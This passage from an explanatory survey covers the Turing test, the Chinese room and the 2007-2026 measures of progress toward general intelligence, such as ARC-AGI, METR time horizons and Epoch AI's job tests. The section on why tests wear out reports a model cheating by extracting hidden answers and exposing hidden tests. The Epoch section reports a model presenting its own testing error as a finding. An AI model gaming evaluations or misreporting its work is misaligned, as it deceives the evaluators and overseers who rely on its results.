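Language models learned from text without the brain scans. In short conversations, the kind of questioning Kapor favored has been one of the least effective, which suggests that text contains more of this knowledge than he thought. However, Kapor had in mind an able judge with two hours for questions. Jones and Bergen left sessions of an hour or more, and judges who are experts in AI or psychology, to future work.

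The bet is still open. Barnett (2020) put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. They have since given the machine an 85 per cent chance of passing on the bet's terms.

### Would a machine that passed understand anything?

Convincing three good judges after two hours each would still not show that a machine understood a word, according to an argument the philosopher John Searle made in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook in English and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the characters it prescribes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

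The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

McCarthy thought Searle was confusing the man with the process that the man carries out. McCarthy's Lisp function eval shows the difference, since it can run a chess program but contains nothing about chess itself. Similarly, a person carrying out the rules from memory might be running a process that understood Chinese, even if the person did not. This answers Searle's version of the argument in which the man memorises the rulebook, but it does not prove that the process understands anything.

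Other critics proposed putting the program in a robot, whose cameras and limbs would connect the program's symbols to real things. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room.

The Chinese room is a serious problem for anyone who takes good answers as proof of inner experience. It matters less for the goal Turing and McCarthy shared, because Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's. A machine that did all the intellectual work people do would reach that goal even if he were right about understanding.

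Ned Block, a philosopher and a referee at the first Loebner contest, made a different objection in 1981. He imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation of a certain length, perhaps an hour. After each remark, the machine would find a stored conversation that began with everything said so far and type its next line. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking behind its replies.

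Block's machine resembles the table of answers that McCarthy and Shannon described in 1956, and nobody could build either one. Block accepted that, because he was arguing against defining intelligence as a way of behaving, not against using the test as a practical criterion.

LLaMa is too small to work this way, with a stored reply for every possible conversation. A typical five-minute conversation in San Diego included four messages from the interrogator. Even if the interrogator had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from each time, there would be 1,000^4, or 10^12, different conversations. At 50 characters per reply and 8 bits per character, the final replies alone would fill 4 × 10^14 bits, about 60 times the size of the model. For the 15-minute games, with 11 messages from each side, the number of conversations rises to 10^33. LLaMa therefore has to compose most of its replies, and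 finding out how requires research on the model's internal workings rather than more transcripts.

### A test of being human

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the Turing test was too hard. He described an island where seagulls are the only animals that fly. The island's philosophers decide that a thing can fly if nobody can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, so bats and helicopters fail. In his view, the Turing test likewise detects only intelligence developed by living in a human body and culture.

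French suggested asking the witnesses to rate invented names on a scale from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a teddy bear or a glamorous film star. The interrogator would collect people's ratings beforehand and see which witness came closer to them. French thought that only a machine that had lived as people do could match the ratings, because they depend on thousands of associations that nobody learns deliberately.

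Text contains many of those associations, and by 2012 French himself thought that huge data collections might let a machine answer such questions. His method could still expose current models, because comparing ratings over a hundred questions could reveal differences that nobody would notice in a chat. The San Diego interrogators had no ratings to compare with.

In 1995 Patrick Hayes, who had worked with McCarthy on the situation calculus, and Kenneth Ford called the test harmful to AI. They objected, among other things, that a machine passes when judges find no difference, which can happen simply because the judges are poor. Jones and Bergen partly addressed this objection by including ELIZA, though a judge who can spot ELIZA may still miss something subtler.

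Hayes and Ford also thought imitation was the wrong aim. A researcher who wants to win the game has to give the machine human weaknesses, such as slow typing and bad arithmetic, which are useless for any other purpose. The San Diego results support this point. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is.

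His reading fits the scores well. GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics, while ELIZA does little more than rearrange a user's words, yet interrogators chose the two about equally often. The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some kind of instructions, and that without them a model would identify itself as an AI. That is a fair defence of the pass, but a score that changes this much when only the instructions differ cannot be measuring intelligence.

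Turing expected that a machine would need intelligence to play the imitation game well, because the interrogator could ask about any subject. Hard questions no longer help the interrogator in the way Turing supposed, because a witness who cannot answer them is now more likely to be the human.

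## Measures of progress toward general intelligence, 2007 to 2026

Success in the imitation game now shows mainly that a model can sound human, and Nilsson's employment test would require trying a machine in many jobs. Since 2007 researchers have looked for measures that don't depend on fooling a judge or employing the machine. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that none has won general acceptance. Each rests on a different idea of general intelligence, so a model can reach the top of one scale and fall well short on another.

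### Rewards in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published the most abstract measure in 2007, in *Universal Intelligence*. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which could be a person or a program, acts step by step, and after each action the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter added up the agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate:

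Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment on a chosen universal machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there were only two environments, whose shortest programs were 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simpler environment and nothing in the other scores 0.8/32 = 0.025. An agent that earns 0.5 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other scores only 0.5/32 + 1/1,024 = 0.017. A program that simulates chess probably needs thousands of bits, so skill at chess alone adds almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent scores well by learning quickly in many simple environments.

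Nobody can calculate the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general method can calculate K, even for a single environment. Proving that a 500-bit program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does. Some of those run for a long time without printing anything, and Turing's 1936 theorem shows that no general procedure can tell whether they ever will.

The scores also depend on the choice of universal machine. If it takes 200 bits to translate programs from one machine to another, an environment's weight can differ by a factor of 2^200 between the two. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a contrived choice of machine can put almost any program near the top or bottom of the scale.

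Researchers have built rough versions of the formula that test an agent on a sample of small, computer-generated environments, but these have not become a standard test for language models. The formula also sets no threshold for general intelligence. It does define intelligence without reference to humans, and McCarthy said that same year that he knew of no such definition.

### Efficiency of learning

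François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that builders can buy almost any amount of skill with enough programmed knowledge or enough practice. Deep Blue had plenty of the former and AlphaZero of the latter. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average over many tasks of

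(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder when a task differs a lot from what the system already knows. Suppose two programs each start with knowledge worth 90 hands of practice at a new card game, and they reach the same skill, one after 10 more hands and the other after 10,000. The measure divides by prior knowledge plus practice, which comes to 100 hands for the first program and 10,090 for the second, so the first counts as about a hundred times as intelligent on this task.

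Chollet's full definition measures these quantities by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. He built a test that approximates it by keeping prior knowledge and experience small. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, describe the format of this test, which now has the name ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the left grid into the right one. The tasks require only what children know by about the age of four, such as what an object is and how to count. A very small task, with numbers for colours, might look like this:

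| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 2 0 0 0 5 | 2 2 2 2 5 |
| Example | 0 3 0 5 0 | 0 3 3 5 0 |
| Test | 4 0 0 5 0 | ? |

The colour spreads to the right until it meets a 5, so the answer is 4 4 4 5 0. Real grids can be as large as 30 by 30, every task has a different rule, and the test-taker gets two attempts. The score is the percentage of answers that are right in every cell. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 per cent.

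Language models did badly on the first ARC-AGI test until they began to reason at length before answering. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 that used a great deal of computing scored 87.5 per cent. Chollet and his colleagues replaced the test in March 2025 with ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules. At least two members of the public had solved each task. The best commercial model at the end of 2025 scored 37.6 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the tests. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent without changing its weights, using a harness that made the model check and revise its answers. This increased the cost from 81 cents to about $30 a task.

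### From under 1 per cent to 100 in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small handmade games. Players get no instructions and have to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1 per cent for that level.

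*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how these two models failed. In one game, Opus noticed that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported the character. It kept clicking in the next level, which required pushing shapes into place.

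OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses, at six settings for how long it reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

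The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense the conversation when it grows long. Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest without it. Retaining more information between moves therefore helped Astra more than reasoning longer about each one.

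ARC Prize reports both scores because they measure different things. It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player does not forget a line of thought after every move and start again from written notes. But the lower score still reflects a weakness, since Astra often failed to write down what it would need later.

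Some of Astra's notes were very good. It invented a shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" meant an ordered plan for moving two mechanisms, and it wrote out the rules of the games in logical form. McCarthy had wanted people to supply such explicit descriptions of the world, but Astra, which learned from text and rewards, produced them itself.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for puzzle skill. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the players who finished. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This is a strong result because leaving out the players who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat.

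Astra's result is weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. Counting actions measures experience within a game, but his formula also divides by everything the system knew beforehand, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The action count also leaves out computing. Astra's best run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

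By November several models were at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. These must be mostly adapter scores or something like them, since the same list has GPT-6 at 99.95. The test still separates the smaller models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.82 per cent.

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, and it repeated this about Astra. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its position is reasonable, because the games are a small sample of human skills. They have definite goals and fixed rules, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. However, the result counts against a claim by Chollet and colleagues in January 2026 that the reasoning of AI systems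 remained limited by the knowledge in their training data. The designers had made the games new and kept cultural knowledge out of them so that systems could not rely on that knowledge.

### Google DeepMind's levels

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and others at Google DeepMind proposed a scale to replace the question of whether a system is AGI. *Levels of AGI* rates performance separately from breadth, so a system can be narrow or general at any level of performance.

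| Level | Performance required | Narrow example in 2023 | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults | Image generators | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
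| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

To reach a given level, a general system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of intellectual tasks, including learning new skills. Physical tasks do not count, which agrees with what Turing and McCarthy asked for. Deep Blue reached level 4 as a narrow system but did not qualify as a general one.

The paper did not include a set of tasks, so anyone rating a model of late 2026 has to decide which tasks belong in the range and how many make up "most". The leading models are well beyond Competent in mathematics but often below it in work that requires judgement.

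Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with a *cognitive framework*, which divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, attention and social cognition. The company proposed giving the same tests to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then showing where each system falls in the human range for each faculty. This gives each system a profile instead of a single level. Many of the tests did not exist yet, and the company offered prizes for designing them.

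### Ten abilities, ten points each

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, and many co-authors had already proposed a way to score AI models with a single number in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult in intellectual matters. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, which a model earns on a set of smaller tests.

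| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on the spot | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories because their weights stay fixed while people use them. Hendrycks and his co-authors call long context windows and files of notes "capability contortions" and give no points for them. A later model that still could not store memories could therefore score at most 90 per cent overall.

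The total depends heavily on adding the scores. Multiplying them would give GPT-5 zero, because one ability is zero. That same month, Fares Fourati proposed a compromise that penalises uneven scores and lowers GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to about 24. Neither method is plainly wrong. Adding makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, as mathematical skill sometimes makes up for a poor memory. But someone who forgets every working day by the next morning could not hold most jobs.

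People who do well in one of these abilities tend to do well in the others, so psychologists can infer a lot about a person from a few tests. Such inferences are not safe for a language model, since GPT-5 scored ten in mathematics and zero in storing memories. The list is still useful for checking that nothing important has been left out.

### How long a task can a model finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to do the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

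chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's *time horizon* and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1/2. Suppose the curve for some model has a horizon of two hours and b = 1. The model then succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. It succeeds on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

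The horizon measures task length by the time people need, though readers often mistake it for the time the model spends working. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

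The horizon of the best model grew from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast in January that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were still too hard for it. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 that take people eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the others.

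In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

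The same proportional increase in task length may not always require the same increase in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a more flexible one. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This affects the early part of METR's trend more than the recent part.

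A larger doubt concerns METR's choice of tasks, which need no background knowledge of a project and which a computer can mark. METR says that its two-hour tasks are what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and that models do worse when people judge the work as a whole. The November update included some work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The best models have nonetheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks in a year.

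Figures from AI companies suggest the same. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take its staff two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 per cent of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed three quarters of the hardest programming jobs. If success falls with task length as it does in METR's tests, a 46 per cent success rate implies a horizon of perhaps two to four hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

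Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent reliability. He extrapolates from benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours and says this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The exact ratio deserves little trust, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours and some of the jobs OpenAI's staff set may have been impossible. Still, it seems well established that benchmarks overstate how well models do ordinary work.

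### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. For each task, Epoch AI lists the requirements it would expect an employee to meet, and people grade the model's work by hand. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and a task counts as ready to hand over only at 100 per cent.

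*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65 per cent. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to follow, but crammed so much into a chart that it was hard to read.

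A second round followed in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

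Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If testers remove every task that models can do, models will fail the tasks that remain. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead is more informative because it shows that two models with similar benchmark results can differ a lot in how much of a job they get right.

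### Why the tests wear out

ARC Prize kept its official tasks private so that nobody could train a model on the answers, but this did not fully protect them. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they gave it grids of plain numbers, yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material. If the public practice tasks are similar enough to the private ones, such training raises the score even though no answer has leaked. Chollet and his colleagues could not tell whether the companies had done this on purpose, or how much it helped.

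Some models look for the answers during the test. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that exposed the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated these attempts, so one number could not represent the model's ability.

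Even an honest result can mislead if the test is flawed. In October, Epoch AI reached verdicts on four benchmarks and found three of them flawed.

Companies also aim their research at what current tests measure, so the tests stop being useful sooner. The three versions of ARC-AGI show how quickly this now happens.

| Test | Released | A later high score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
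| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 89.2%, June 2026 | 15 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9%, September 2026 | 5 months |

Ten entries in ARC Prize's list now have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5 per cent, so the benchmark cannot distinguish between them.

One response is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of unsolved research problems in mathematics, so no answer can leak into the training data. This approach works only where someone can check a new answer, and the benchmark covers only mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski discuss why saturation is less alarming than it seems, and how AI can help people build new tests faster.

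Chollet expects tests to become less useful as AI improves, and his criterion for AGI allows for this. He wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By this standard, saturating one test does not establish AGI. But the criterion does not measure how far away AGI is, and a failure to find such tasks might only mean that the test designers had run out of ideas. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, which is not easy for ordinary people either.

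### One model on every measure

GPT-6 Astra has results on more of these measures than most models, so it shows how far they disagree.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra's result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate it | Undefined |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter | 99.9% | Almost nothing |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness | 62.7% | 37 points |
| Levels of AGI | Depends on the tasks chosen | Depends on the tasks chosen |
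| The ten abilities | The 2025 paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | At least 10 points, if Astra stores no long-term memories |
| Time horizon | About a working week | The scale has no end |
| Epoch AI's tasks | 65% of requirements, no task up to standard | 35 points, or every task |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A computer can check the results of ARC-AGI-3 and most of METR's tasks, and developers can use such results as rewards in training. Success on Epoch AI's tasks often depends on someone's judgement of what is interesting or clear. Astra's ability varies widely even among tasks with definite answers. It scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI's own figures, which AGI Society quotes. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*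 that it set a record in mathematics on Epoch AI's index but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

The measures also differ in whom they compare Astra with. ARC-AGI-3 compares it with members of the public who have never seen the game, METR with professionals new to the project, and Epoch AI with employees who know what the organisation wants. A model can easily beat the public at an unfamiliar game and still fall short of an experienced employee.

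To measure progress toward general intelligence by time horizon, someone has to choose the horizon that counts as general intelligence. If it is a working year of 2,000 hours, Astra needs another 5.6 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the present rate. A 40-year career would require 11 doublings and take more than three years. METR's data give no reason to prefer either threshold and do not show that the rate will last.

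The last difference is between partial and complete success. If a piece of work has ten requirements and a model has a 65 per cent chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about once in 75 attempts (0.65^10 ≈ 0.013). To get half of such work completely right, it would have to meet each requirement 93 per cent of the time. A model that scores 65 per cent can therefore be a helpful assistant and still be unable to take over a single job. McCarthy's goal of human-level AI depends more on a model's weakest abilities than on its average.

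## The dispute over whether general intelligence has arrived, 2023 to 2026

People began to claim that machines had general intelligence before most of these measures existed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading public model. They admitted that the models of the time had many flaws, but predicted that people would look back on them as the first true examples of AGI, much as people now regard the primitive ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

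Their case distinguishes breadth from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely write, but they could attempt almost any task. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), Agüera y Arcas explains that a language model, like a chess program, trains on a single task, but predicting the next word well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. Users can then ask the model to do things nobody trained it to do. He suspects that any machine that masters language gains this wider ability. People, by contrast, may still be able to play chess or compose music after losing language through brain damage.

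If AGI means breadth alone, it is hard to deny that it has arrived. Google DeepMind also rated ChatGPT as general on its 2023 scale, at the lowest of five levels. But a definition with no minimum level of skill is much easier to meet than McCarthy's goal of machines that can do any intellectual task people can.

### The argument in *Nature*

The best-known case for a stronger claim appeared in February 2026. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answered yes. They started from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then asked for enough breadth and depth, meaning strong performance in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical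 reasoning. They judged how much was enough from familiar cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't, even if nobody can say exactly where the line falls.

Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, writes that the four allow a general intelligence to make mistakes, be ignorant of whole fields and work quite differently from a brain, and do not require it to surpass people. Chen thinks many critics confuse general intelligence with superintelligence. No person has mastered both number theory and surgery, so he sees no reason to demand it of a machine.

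The argument is an *inference to the best explanation*, which means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do. We cannot look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from what they say and the problems they solve. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues apply the same method to machines and sort the evidence into three tiers.

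| Tier | Evidence | Their verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Met |
| Expert | Gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Met |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not met, but few people meet it either |

The San Diego trials, in which interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, could support the lowest tier. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is good evidence for the highest tier in mathematics, though a mathematician steered the work. The weakest part of the table is "practical reasoning" at expert level. Epoch AI found in the autumn that none of the leading models did any of Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of employees.

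### The same answers from different causes

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, attacked the inference in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026). He revived the objection McCarthy and Shannon made to Turing in 1956, that a table of stored replies could answer well without intelligence. Maudlin considered it irrelevant that nobody could build such a table. He argued that if something unintelligent can give good answers, how large it must be is an open question.

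He also argued that judging machines and people differently on the same output is not prejudice. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that someone has been filling the shops with imitations. Similarly, we know that a person taking an examination has a human brain and no telephone, and that engineers built the language model to produce text like ours.

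This is right about evidence in general, but how much it matters depends on the test. Suppose a system that understands a subject passes an examination 90 per cent of the time. If the answers are on the web, a system that has memorised them may pass just as often, so a pass doesn't help us distinguish the two. If the questions are new, the memoriser may pass only 1 per cent of the time, so a pass is 90 times as likely from the system that understands. A system that proved an open problem such as the Riemann hypothesis could not have memorised the proof, and Maudlin would have to fall back on his view that intelligence requires a process suitably like our own. Chen and colleagues reject that requirement, and no experiment will settle the disagreement.

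*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, 2026) gives examples of similar behaviour with different causes. In 1964 two psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from those without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but that did not mean they could reason about people. In a more recent experiment, language models and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. The people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement when evidence was thin, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the material was marked as uncertain. The experiment is better evidence than the pigeon study because it identifies a difference that would matter to someone relying on the ratings.

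The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) sent *Nature* a different objection, titled *AI and the human mind*. It argues that we explain people's behaviour by their intelligence because we have no complete account of how the human mind works. With a language model, the known mechanism of predicting tokens already explains the behaviour, leaving nothing for intelligence to explain. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism cannot account for.

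Every program's behaviour follows from its instructions and its input, so Vannacci's condition rules out AGI on any digital computer, although he says he does not think AGI is impossible. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also explains less than he supposes. Researchers still had to trace the separate pathways Claude uses to add 36 and 59 to learn how it gets that sum right. Bergen said of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing had noticed in 1948 that people are less inclined to see intelligence in anything whose behaviour they can explain. That seems a fair description of Vannacci's intuition, but Turing offered it as a fact about observers.

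Eryk Salvaggio, who studies AI and the humanities at Cambridge, thinks the reasoning is circular. Turing could treat humanlike conversation as a sign of thought because nobody had yet built machines to produce it. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026), he argues that companies now design their systems to produce these signs, then offer them as evidence. He would say that a model that passes a bar examination behaves as if it knows the law.

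The charge is fair for the imitation game, where written instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang doubled GPT-4.5's score. It is much weaker for tasks such as programming and proofs, where success does not depend on an observer's impression. Salvaggio accepts this for programming, since code either runs or it doesn't, and it is hard to tell a machine that can code from one that only behaves as if it can.

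### Parrots, oracles and bodies

In their article, Chen and colleagues answered ten objections, including the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine pieces of their training text and must therefore fail on anything new. Early in 2026 Quattrociocchi and his co-authors could reply that the open problems AI had solved were often obscure, and that it had solved them by searching quickly through known techniques. Proofs from later that year rebut the point about obscurity. The point about known techniques still has some force, because Alpöge pushed Claude to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, though mathematicians often make discoveries that way too.

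A related claim is that models can only *interpolate* between examples they have seen, not *extrapolate* beyond them. One contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, replied that this distinction fails when data have very many dimensions. Suppose a text has 100 independent features, and a new text has a 95 per cent chance of falling within the range of the training examples on each one. It will do so on all 100 only 0.6 per cent of the time (0.95^100 ≈ 0.006). Almost every new text would therefore fall outside that range on at least one feature, and a model that handles it has extrapolated in this sense. The contributor thought it more useful to look inside the models for the procedures they have learned.

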